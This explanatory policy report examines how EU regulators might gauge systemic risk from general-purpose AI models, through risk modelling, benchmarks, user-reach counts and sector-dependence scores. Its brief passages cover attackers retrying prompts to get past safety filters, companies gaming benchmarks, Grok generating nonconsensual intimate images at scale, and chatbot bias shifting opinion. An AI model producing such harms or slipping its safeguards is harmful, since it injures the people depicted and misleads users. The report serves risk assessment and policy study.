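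If the two errors are unrelated, the extremes are unlikely to coincide. If each range is a 90 per cent interval and the values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent interval for the result runs from about $8 million to about $200 million. The median is still $40 million, but the average is about $65 million because a few very high values pull it up. The model would meet a legal limit of $100 million on either figure, but the true harm would still have an 18 per cent chance of exceeding it. A legislature would have to decide how large a chance to accept.

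The errors in the two inputs may also be related. If richer targets attract more groups, both inputs will tend to be high together, and the interval will widen towards the full hundredfold range.

### What published estimates look like

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models for scenarios ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable institutions. Each model has the same four components: actors, attempts, success rates and harm. Many of the researchers work at SaferAI, a research organisation whose method is set out in full in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

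Each risk model divides an attack into steps that must all succeed, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, so small improvements across the steps compound. An attack with five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, works about 33 per cent of the time. If the chance for each step rises to 90 per cent, the attack works about 59 per cent of the time.

To estimate how much AI helps, the researchers asked experts what attackers could achieve with a model capable of solving certain benchmark tasks. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine considered one scenario, a ransom attack on a small or medium-sized business. Each expert estimated about ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. The experts then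 discussed their differences and estimated again. Finally, the researchers used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values from the experts' ranges many times and combining them into a distribution of yearly losses.

Repeating this for every scenario would have needed thousands of estimates, so the researchers also used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts. In the ransom scenario, where they could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimate of how much AI increased total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimate.

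The results for the other eight scenarios rest on the simulated experts, with one human expert checking for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk. In the other two the risk fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original ones, which excluded the high values that raise an average. These decreases therefore seem to reflect a flaw in the method more than a real change in crime.

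The human estimates also had problems. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. The combined distribution was so skewed that its mean lay above the middle half of the results. Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied a similar calculation to the release of a model. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The result depends heavily on this estimate, and losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. For a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they calculated that a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent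 of what public release would allow to keep the added harm from exceeding $1 billion a year. By simple proportion, that figure would be about 7.5 per cent if cybercrime cost $100 billion a year and 0.75 per cent if it cost $1 trillion.

The researchers say that most of the other inputs are their own guesses. They also note that they compare a yearly total, which could come from many small thefts, with a legal figure for a single incident. They found too little evidence to give any number for biological weapons.

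Both groups made simplifying assumptions about how the inputs are correlated. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, with little justification. Five inputs have ten pairwise correlations to estimate and ten inputs have forty-five, so estimating them all soon demands too much of experts. This criticism comes from within the field, since some of the researchers also worked on SaferAI's risk models.

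In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from different types of AI risk would be over five years, including damage to rights and democracy. These estimates could help a government decide which dangers deserve attention, but they don't show how much risk one company's new model would add.

### What tests can contribute

Better tests could replace some of the guesses. Anterola and colleagues propose that extra safeguards apply once a model completes an entire simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, a trigger that doesn't depend on their financial estimates. No model released before 2026 had done so. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

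To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But under their statistical method, a single success puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run can still meet the requirement. A model's ability can also go undetected by chance, since a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten attempts.

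*Safety benchmarks* test for specific harmful behaviour rather than general ability. Vanschoren (2025) reviewed them for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. He found that tests for cyberattacks were fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. Many benchmarks cover only narrow topics, and without standard procedures, companies could manipulate their results. He concludes that a simple numerical score can't fully describe a model's risk.

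One of the broader benchmarks, AI Luminate, covers twelve hazards and keeps some of its prompts secret to prevent gaming. Many models fail it more than 10 per cent of the time. That rate is worrying, but it isn't the probability of harm, because most users never ask for anything dangerous and many dangerous answers cause no harm. But a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 65 per cent.

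Vanschoren proposes testing in two stages. All general-purpose models would take a cheap test of general capability and be checked for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that scored well on capability, showed warning signs or served a sensitive field such as medicine would undergo expensive safety tests. This would save money, but it fits poorly with his warning that models below the frontier can be dangerous. A mediocre model that is unexpectedly good at chemistry could miss the second stage, because the first has no check for chemical weapons.

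Experiments with people measure a model's help more directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could search the internet, but only one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

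Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The group with AI showed signs of a modest benefit. It did better on four of the five tasks and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. An analysis that combined all the tasks suggested a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

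The trial is strong evidence that using a model with high benchmark scores doesn't automatically make a novice a competent laboratory worker. But although it is the largest trial of its kind made public, it leaves roughly tenfold uncertainty about how much AI changes the success rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6 per cent, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many participants in total as this one had. By the time anyone had recruited and trained them and published the results, companies would probably have replaced the models tested.

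Studies can be done faster without a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 participants from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 from scientific or technical ones on written questions and programming tasks. But such tests leave out the manual skills that Hong and colleagues set out to measure.

### Companies choose their own limits

Providers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must use this uncertain evidence to decide whether to release a model. To do so, they must define *risk tiers*, or levels of risk, and *acceptance criteria*, which determine whether the risk at each level is acceptable. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the tiers must be measurable, based on capabilities and set in advance. But each provider decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

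Setting the tiers in advance stops a company from relaxing its standards the week before a launch. It doesn't make one company's standards comparable with another's. Anterola and colleagues put the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks side by side:

| Framework | Cyber threshold | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | Model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities | Capability |
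| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Capability |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Model helps enough with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Harm |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None, although the company continues to test for cyber capabilities | – |

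The same model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, for example if few attackers could get access to it. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a risk threshold but includes no figure for "severe". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

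The Code doesn't settle how to estimate the risk either. Its safety chapter (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) says that appropriate measures will often require at least the "state of the art", but Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is. Two companies could follow the Code in good faith and reach opposite decisions about similar models because they estimate the risk with different methods and compare the results with different limits.

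Companies know their own models best, and a common numerical limit would be hard to defend while the estimates are so uncertain, so there is a case for letting each provider set its own. But the public bears much of the risk, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much is acceptable. The AI Office could at least require every provider to estimate the probability of the same few scenarios, over the same period and from the same starting point. Providers could still choose different limits, but outsiders could compare them.

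### Lessons from reactors and aircraft

Other industries use numerical limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries, companies must keep reducing any risk between two such limits until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth.

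Even these industries differ in how much risk they accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. How much danger to accept remains a political choice, even after long experience with risk estimates.

The main objection to copying these industries is that they have failure records and AI mostly doesn't. Engineers can specify and test the ways aircraft parts wear out, but a general-purpose model can fail in ways that nobody has listed. Some of the danger also comes from people trying to defeat the safeguards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that cyberattackers adapt to new defences, which quickly makes risk models built on past data obsolete.

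Supporters of risk modelling reply that the nuclear industry began estimating risk without a long record of disasters. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure from the probabilities of smaller events. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by SaferAI's researchers on the forum LessWrong, cites the study as a precedent for publishing imperfect first estimates. One commenter answered that cyberattacks and loss of control are very different from nuclear accidents, and suspected that asking experts for the final probability would work better. The researchers agreed that loss of control is very different but were less sure that cyberattacks are.

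Asking experts only for the final probability might produce an equally accurate number, but it would hide their reasons. If one expert expects $4 million in added harm from the attacks on clinics and another expects $400 million, a detailed risk model can show that they disagree about the number of criminal groups rather than about AI, and someone can then count the groups. That is a good reason to require estimates based on detailed risk models, but not to use a single number to decide whether a company may release an AI model.

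An estimate of expected harm also can't distinguish systemic from ordinary risk, because the estimate is the same whether the thousand clinics fail independently or together. Safety regulators in other industries often deal with this by setting separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many at once. An AI regulator could likewise limit the yearly chance that 100 or more clinics fail together. In the earlier example, that chance is one in a hundred if they all depend on the same model, and practically zero if they don't. To calculate it, the regulator would need to know how many clinics use the model and how many of them have another way to check a dose.

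## How can the number of people a model reaches be counted?

The European Commission is guided by the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act when it designates a model, and two of these criteria are counts of users. Under one, the law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market if it has been "made available" to at least 10,000 registered business users based in the EU. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

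The model behind the thousand clinics would fall far short of the first figure even if each clinic counted as a business user. If the clinics all bought their dosing software from one company, the model's developer might have only one registered business user.

Exceeding 10,000 doesn't automatically put a model in the regulated class, because the presumption covers only one of the criteria the Commission has to consider.

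### What is a registered business user?

"Made available" could mean that businesses are able to use the model or that they actually do. Suppose a cloud company offers dozens of models to 30,000 business customers in the EU and adds a new one. If access is enough, the new model exceeds the threshold on its first day, before anyone has used it. If only actual use counts and 400 customers try it, the model stays far below the threshold. Counting everyone with access fits the wording slightly better, but counting actual use fits the criterion's purpose better, because a model that nobody uses has no impact on the market.

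"Registered" is unclear too. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and run it on their own computers, so its developer may have no registered users. A popular app has many registered users, including some who tried it once in 2024 and never came back. The annex sets no period in which a user must have been active.

The annex also leaves open whether a business user is a company or one employee's account. According to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*, which cites Bloomberg, OpenAI claimed more than 9 million paid business accounts for ChatGPT in February 2026. That is 900 times the annex's figure of 10,000, but the accounts are worldwide and a company may hold many. If companies held 50 accounts on average and one company in ten was in the EU, OpenAI would have about 18,000 business customers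 there. At 100 accounts per company, it would have 9,000 and fall below the annex's figure, even though ChatGPT is one of the world's most widely used AI services.

If each account counts as a user, a threshold of 10,000 users is too low to do much to distinguish the leading commercial models from one another. One large bank could supply that many by buying accounts for its staff.

### Counting the people who use a model directly

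*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that avoids several of these ambiguities. The paper, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, is in the same series as the studies on training compute and benchmark scores. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model by sending it inputs and receiving responses.

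Their measure is the number of users who send a model more than *N* requests within a time *T*. They suggest a month for *T*. Companies would report up to three numbers for each model:

- registered users of an app or website who send the model more than *N* requests;
- for apps and websites that don't require registration, the IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) that send more than *N* requests;
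- customers who send more than *N* requests through an *API*, a programming interface that lets other software use the model.

IP addresses are the least precise of the three. One person may use several, such as one at home and another on a phone, and everyone in an office may share one. For the API, Röttger and colleagues prefer counting customers to counting requests, because one customer may send millions of requests. They also reject counting access keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, because one customer can create many keys and a key isn't tied to a particular model.

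The choice of *N* can decide whether a model crosses a user threshold. Suppose that in one month 8 million people in the EU send a model more than two requests, but only 3 million send more than twenty. If legal consequences begin at 5 million users, the model exceeds the threshold when *N* is two but not when *N* is twenty. Röttger and colleagues don't choose a number, but they want *N* to be higher than one, to leave out people who try a model once, and low enough to include casual users.

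Any company that lets people use the model would have to report, including a cloud company that hosts another developer's model. To spare small companies, the rule would exempt those below a threshold, which Röttger and colleagues expect to be in the thousands of users across all of a company's models. They think hundreds of companies would have to report. They base the threshold on users instead of revenue or staff because a very small company can serve many people. Each company would send the regulator a monthly table with one line per model, and the regulator would add up the figures for each model.

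A second threshold, the trigger, would determine when a model's total is high enough to count towards systemic risk. Röttger and colleagues suggest setting it in the millions, but there is too little public information about EU users to choose a precise figure. They would therefore start reporting several months before fixing either threshold. The regulator could then choose a reporting threshold that captures, for example, 90 per cent of all use.

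Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports. This is a serious gap, because a company that only hosts someone else's model could argue that it has no duty to count anyone. Without hosting companies' figures, the regulator would lack much of the information about open-weight models.

### Why not use downloads or surveys?

Using public figures would not require companies to cooperate. Anyone can look up how often a model has been downloaded from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, or how often people search for its name on Google. But a company may download a model once to build an app that a million people use, and automated tests may download a model a thousand times without anyone using it. Röttger and colleagues reject all such figures because they don't measure how many people use a model in a given month, or how many of those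 people are in the EU. Download counts also don't exist for models that a company keeps on its own servers, and anyone can inflate the number of times a model is mentioned online.

Surveys have a different weakness because most people don't know which model they are using. The AI Act regulates models, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 6 August 2024, but a survey respondent is likely to know only the name ChatGPT. A regulator would also have to survey large samples in every member state repeatedly as models gained and lost users.

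Company records can identify which model a person used, but a developer could game a count based on them. Suppose 12 million people use an app, and its developer divides them equally among three slightly different versions of a model. If each version counts as a separate model, each has 4 million users, and none reaches a trigger of 5 million. An app that chooses a different model for each question could unintentionally have a similar effect, because a person might not send more than *N* requests to any one model. A regulator could prevent this by treating versions that share most of their training as one model.

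### People affected by a model they don't use

Röttger and colleagues leave *indirect exposure* out of the count, such as reading an article without knowing that a model wrote it, or receiving an automated decision based on a model's analysis. They argue that including it would make the count meaningless, because almost every internet user would be within reach of the major models.

This exclusion leaves many of the clinics' patients out of the count. If each of the thousand clinics has five doctors who use the model, its reach is 5,000 people. If each clinic has 10,000 consultations a year, the doctors may use the model in 10 million consultations a year, but the count includes none of the patients who could receive a wrong dose. For the same reason, the count leaves out job applicants whom recruitment software rejects.

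Hacker and colleagues give the example of the chatbot Grok, which produced intimate images of people without their consent, at scale, on the social media platform X. One person can make such an image and thousands can see it, but a count of direct users would rise by only one and might not include the person pictured. X reported to the Commission that it had 115.1 million monthly users in the EU, which gives a better idea of how many people might see the images.

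Röttger and colleagues are right that the total would be useless if it included everyone who has ever seen a model's output. But a regulator could collect a separate count of people who have been the subject of an important decision that a model helped to make. Clinics know how many patients they treat, and employers know how many applications their software screens.

### A worked example

Suppose a company develops an open-weight model and offers it through its own chatbot and an API. A second company uses the API to run an app that helps children with homework. A third downloads the model and hosts it on its own website. The figures are invented and cover people in the EU who sent more than *N* requests in one month.

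| How people use the model | Who reports | Users reported |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's chatbot | Developer | 3,000,000 |
| API | Developer | 2,000 |
| Homework app | Homework company | 1,500,000 |
| Independent website | Website's owner | 600,000 |
| **Total** | | **5,102,000** |

If only the developer reported, the total would be 3,002,000. The 1.5 million users of the homework app would appear as one API customer, and the users of the independent website would not appear at all. This undercounting is the reason for collecting reports from every company that offers the model.

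Adding the reports together counts some users twice. The homework company appears once as an API customer and again through its users, but that adds only one user in 5 million. People who use the model in more than one place cause a larger error. If 400,000 children use both the homework app and the developer's chatbot, and 100,000 other people use both the chatbot and the independent website, the model has only about 4.6 million distinct users. The reported total would then exceed a trigger of 5 million even though the true number is below it.

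Double counting adds 11 per cent in this example. Röttger and colleagues expect its effect to be negligible, which may be true of models far from the trigger. The regulator can't remove the overlap without matching people's identities across companies, which would intrude on their privacy. But it can calculate that the true number is between 3,000,000, the largest single entry, and 5,102,000, the total. Surveys could narrow this range, because most people can remember whether they use both a homework app and a chatbot, even though few know which model they use.

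The count can also miss people. If the reporting threshold is 5,000 users and 300 small websites each offer the model to 4,000 people, up to 1.2 million users go unreported. Röttger and colleagues expect a few large companies to serve most users, which would limit this error, but they have no data to check this.

### The 45 million line and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million average monthly users is roughly one in ten people in the EU, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission*. Services above it must examine systemic risks including illegal content and harm to minors, fundamental rights and elections. Reach therefore determines which companies have duties, while the risks they must examine are listed separately. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does.

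On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, classing it as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The law firm Pinsent Masons describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service to come under the EU's strictest online safety rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

The designation was based on an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the six months to March 2026. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of about 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. That is more than four times the threshold, and about four in ten people in the EU if each user is a different person. The average has grown quickly from the 41.3 million that Search Engine Land reported for the six months to March 2025.

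Agence Europe reported that OpenAI had announced a figure of 120 million in October 2025, already well above the threshold. The Commission designated the service ten months later, and the duties begin up to four months after designation. A reach test can identify a risk only after people have started using a product, and in this case about fifteen months will have passed between the announcement and the deadline for compliance.

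It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The European Commission's list of designated services names ChatGPT as a whole, but the user figure beside it is for the search function, and as of November 2026 the list marked the text of the decision "not yet available". Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering the part of the product that retrieves information but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the decision doesn't appear to separate the functions. They think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but consider the matter unsettled.

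If a patient asks ChatGPT about a dose and it searches the web before answering, the answer falls within the part that the Commission has clearly covered. If it answers from the model alone, OpenAI could argue that the duties don't apply. In an interview with Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, the company's product lead Adam Fry said that ChatGPT searches the web for health questions, where people want current and factual information. Whether the duties apply would then depend partly on a product decision that OpenAI can change.

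The legal result can also depend on whether a chatbot is offered on its own or as part of another service. A source at the Commission told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. The law could therefore apply differently to two chatbots with the same number of users.

Even for ordinary websites, the total depends on whom a company counts. In the Commission's list, LinkedIn has 45.2 million users who log in, barely above the threshold, and 132.5 million visits by people who don't. The shopping site Zalando has 74.5 million monthly users across its whole retail business, which is above the threshold, but only 26.8 million for content from other sellers, which is below it. Companies report these numbers themselves, although the Commission may challenge their calculations.

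OpenAI's published numbers don't show how many people in the EU use a particular model. The average of 185.6 million users is for a search service that may run on several models, and OpenAI warns against relying on it for other purposes. Fry's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users covers all of ChatGPT worldwide. Neither figure includes people who use OpenAI's models through another company's product.

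The platform law averages users over six months, and the Commission may revoke a designation only after a service has stayed below 45 million for a year, as Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* explains. The Joint Research Centre study has no such feature. If a regulator judged models by monthly totals, a model with 4.9 million users in May, 5.1 million in June and 4.8 million in July would cross a trigger of 5 million twice in three months. With an average, the provider would not gain and lose duties over such small changes.

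### Does wide use create a risk of its own?

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the stricter rules for ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox were in line with their "large impact on our citizens and society" (Euronews, 2026). But the Commission had counted users, and a large audience shows only that a product could have a large impact.

Röttger and colleagues explain that chatbots influence what people read and how they think about it, so a small bias in one model can add up to a change in society when millions of people use it. A model might tend to argue against regulating AI, repeat gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, treat American customs as normal everywhere, or mislead people about climate change. It can do any of this without being especially capable or being misused.

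This kind of risk is systemic because the bias pushes people in the same direction. Suppose 10 million people use a model and it changes the opinion of one in 1,000 on some political question. If it always pushes them the same way, one side gains 10,000 supporters. If it pushes each of them in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel out, and the typical net gain is only about 100, the square root of 10,000. With a hundred times as many users, the gain from a shared bias would grow a hundredfold, to 1 million, while the gain from random changes would grow only tenfold, to about 1,000.

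A count of users measures one factor in the risk. A regulator would also need to know how biased the model is, which it could test by asking the same question in many ways, and how much the model's answers change people's minds. It would also need to consider what people would have read otherwise, because a slightly biased chatbot may do little harm if it replaces a heavily biased website.

Röttger and colleagues say that these risks are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities, since reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", but that they are "almost certainly materialising right now" because so many people already use the models. The claim about severity fits slow changes in opinion better than sudden faults. If a faulty update gave bad answers to 20 million health questions in one day, and one in 100,000 of those answers led to a serious injury, 200 people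 would be seriously injured. That is four times the casualty figure in the American state laws, although lawyers could dispute whether the injuries came from a single incident.

The claim that harm is already happening is plausible, but the study supports it with reasoning and cites no measured change in society. Data on how people use chatbots can show that they are exposed. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* reports that 20.2 per cent of messages on consumer ChatGPT plans in September 2026 sought information, up from 16.7 per cent in July 2024. These figures, which come from OpenAI's monthly samples of a million messages, include requests for recipes and products, so a smaller share could affect someone's view of politics or society.

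Even exposure is hard to measure consistently. In an earlier paper, OpenAI and Harvard researchers put information-seeking at 24 per cent of use by mid-2025, while the newer series gives 18.3 per cent for June 2025. Both classified messages using the same instructions but sampled the messages differently.

To show an effect on opinion, researchers would need to compare similar people who had used different models or none. Comparing users with non-users could mislead, because people who choose to use chatbots may already think differently. Randomly assigning volunteers to models would avoid this problem, but detecting a small effect would take a very large trial. If opinion were evenly divided and a model shifted it by 0.1 percentage points (the one in 1,000 of the earlier example), a simple trial would need about 3.9 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting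 the shift. A shift of one percentage point would need about 39,000 in each group. A trial that found no effect would therefore not rule out one large enough to decide a close election.

The Digital Services Act may produce better evidence. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that ChatGPT's designation will let approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Such studies can measure lost visits much more easily than changes in what people believe.

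### Would a reach test draw attention away from frontier models?

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a test based on reach alone would bring in more providers and could dilute the AI Act's focus on what some see as the most critical risks. The AI Office would need staff who understand bias and social effects as well as staff who understand weapons and cyberattacks. Some governments regard bias as a political matter rather than a safety issue, so a reach test could make the law more contentious.

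Some of the resulting duties would also have little to do with the risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must protect the models' parameters from theft, which is important for a model that could help someone build a weapon but doesn't stop a chatbot from repeating stereotypes. The Act also defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and a provider could object that bias in an older model isn't.

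The threshold determines how much a reach test would dilute the AI Office's attention. If 10,000 business accounts were enough, the office might have to examine a long list of ordinary commercial products. A threshold of several million users would add far fewer models, since many of the most widely used ones are probably near the frontier already. If the office supervised 15 frontier models and the test added five older ones, its caseload would grow by a third. The extra work would be smaller if providers of the older models had lighter duties, such as testing for bias and sharing data with researchers.

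That is a better answer to the dilution argument than ignoring reach, because a model doesn't become harmless to its users when a rival overtakes it. But a count of users can't show how much they depend on the model. A chatbot that 5 million people ask for recipes meets a trigger of 5 million, while a model that advises 200 engineers in the control rooms of Europe's power grids falls far below it. Röttger and colleagues leave such critical settings out of their method because the place of use matters there, not the number of users.

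## How can dependence across sectors be measured?

Suppose 10 million people use Model A for recipes, travel plans and homework. Only 8,150 people use Model B, but they work at 40 hospitals and three companies that process card payments, none of which can function without it. If Model A goes offline for a day, most of its users will try a rival or wait, but the same outage of Model B will force the hospitals to postpone surgery and leave many shops unable to take cards.

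A measure of dependence needs to cover four things that a user count leaves out:

- *concentration*, the extent to which customers rely on a few suppliers;
- *substitutability*, how easily customers can replace a supplier or do without it;
- *interconnection*, the extent to which the failure of one service disrupts others;
- *correlated failure*, the failure of many users or products at the same time because they depend on the same or similar models.

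Market concentration is an incomplete measure of dependence, because the potential harm also depends on how quickly customers can switch suppliers and whether different suppliers' models make the same mistakes. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, takes a similar view of banks' technology suppliers. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), it says that concentration or a lack of substitutes alone doesn't necessarily pose a systemic risk, but the two together could when a service fails.

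### Harm to organisations that don't use the model

Interconnection is the hardest of the four to measure, because a failure can reach organisations that have never used the model. Suppose that losing Model B cuts the capacity of the payment system by 60 per cent and that of hospitals by 50 per cent. Pharmacies don't use the model, but they would lose 40 per cent of their sales if all card payments stopped. With payment capacity down 60 per cent, they lose 24 per cent. Some patients then can't get medicine to take home, so hospitals can't discharge them. If hospitals lose one percentage point of capacity for every five per cent of sales that pharmacies lose, their total loss rises from 50 to about 55 per cent.

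This is a small *cascading failure*, in which one breakdown causes the next. To calculate the effects of a larger one, a regulator would need a table showing how much each sector loses when each of the others stops. A table for ten sectors has 90 entries, most of which vary with the length of the outage. For example, pharmacies can accept cash for a day but may run short of change by the end of the week.

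### The score for global banks

Bank regulators use simpler indicators to avoid modelling every link. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, scores large banks by how much their failure would damage the world economy. Its *Global systemically important banks* weights five categories at 20 per cent each: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, substitutability and complexity. Size has one indicator and the other categories have between two and four. One indicator of substitutability is the value of the payments a bank handles.

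For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's figure by the total for all banks in the sample and multiplies the result by 10,000, so a bank with 3 per cent of the total scores 300. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, and any bank above the cut-off of 130 must hold extra capital. The cut-off is close to the average score, which would be about 133 with the minimum sample of 75 banks. The 2025 list contained 29 banks, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*.

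The extra capital rises in steps. The BIS, the international bank that hosts the Committee, lists a surcharge of 1 per cent for scores from 130 to 229 and 3.5 per cent for scores from 530 to 629. AI law could use similar steps so that a small change in a model's score would not trigger every duty at once.

Supervisors can also add a bank that scores below the cut-off, but only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to propose a lower capital requirement than a higher one, while the reverse is true for supervisors from other countries. A similar rule would be useful for AI, because a government may be reluctant to burden its country's leading developer.

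The score measures the impact of a bank's failure, not its likelihood. That would make it easier to apply to AI models, but a high score alone wouldn't prove systemic risk under the EU AI Act, where probability also matters.

### Scoring two models

The next table scores Models A and B in the same way. All the figures are invented, and a regulator could choose other indicators.

| Category | Indicator, as a share of the total for all models | Model A | Model B |
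|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Direct users | 500 | 0 |
| Cross-border activity | Use outside the developer's home country | 300 | 20 |
| Interconnectedness | Business products built on the model | 100 | 40 |
| Substitutability | Essential services with no replacement within a day | 0 | 1,000 |
| Complexity | Actions taken without human approval | 50 | 40 |
| **Average** | | **190** | **220** |
| **Average with the banks' cap** | | **190** | **120** |

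Model A has 10 million of the 200 million users in the sample, or 5 per cent, which gives it 500 points for size. Model B has 8,150 users, so its size score rounds to zero. But the hospitals and payment companies that use Model B make up 43, or 10 per cent, of the 430 essential services that depend on a model and cannot replace it within a day. This gives Model B 1,000 points for substitutability. Both models have overall scores above 130, and Model B's is slightly higher.

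The last row applies another of the Basel Committee's rules. In 2013, the Committee found that substitutability was raising the scores of banks dominant in payments, underwriting and custody more than it had intended, so it capped that category at 500 points, which limits its contribution to the average to 100 points. A bank that handled all the world's payments but scored nothing in the other categories would stay below the cut-off unless supervisors added it. Under the same cap, Model B's score falls to 120 and it is no longer regulated, while the recipe chatbot stays above the cut-off.

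The cap is therefore a poor fit for AI, and so are the equal weights. If there were no cap, and substitutability counted for 40 per cent and each of the other categories for 15 per cent, Model A would score about 143 and Model B 415. Statistics can't determine the right weights, because choosing them means deciding how many inconvenienced chatbot users matter as much as one closed hospital.

Scoring by share of the total can also understate a model's importance as AI use grows. Suppose the number of essential services that depend on AI grows from 430 to 4,300, while Model B still supports the same 43. Its substitutability score falls from 1,000 to 100, although the hospitals would be in just as much trouble without it. A regulator could prevent this by adding a fixed minimum, such as 20 hospitals that can't operate without the model.

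The totals also require data from every important supplier. The Basel Committee collects its data from at least 75 large banks, and it expects banks with exposures above €200 billion to publish their indicators. An AI regulator would first have to find the 430 essential services.

### The test for technology suppliers

The EU already looks for critical suppliers in finance. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, the European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets can designate a technology company as critical to the financial sector. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets out the criteria. At the first stage, which counts only services that support critical or important functions, a supplier must meet all of these conditions:

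- In at least one category of financial firm, it serves at least 10 per cent of the firms, and its customers hold at least 10 per cent of the category's assets.
- Its customers include systemically important banks, either one of global importance, three of lesser importance, or one of lesser importance with a very high score. They also include systemically important firms other than banks.
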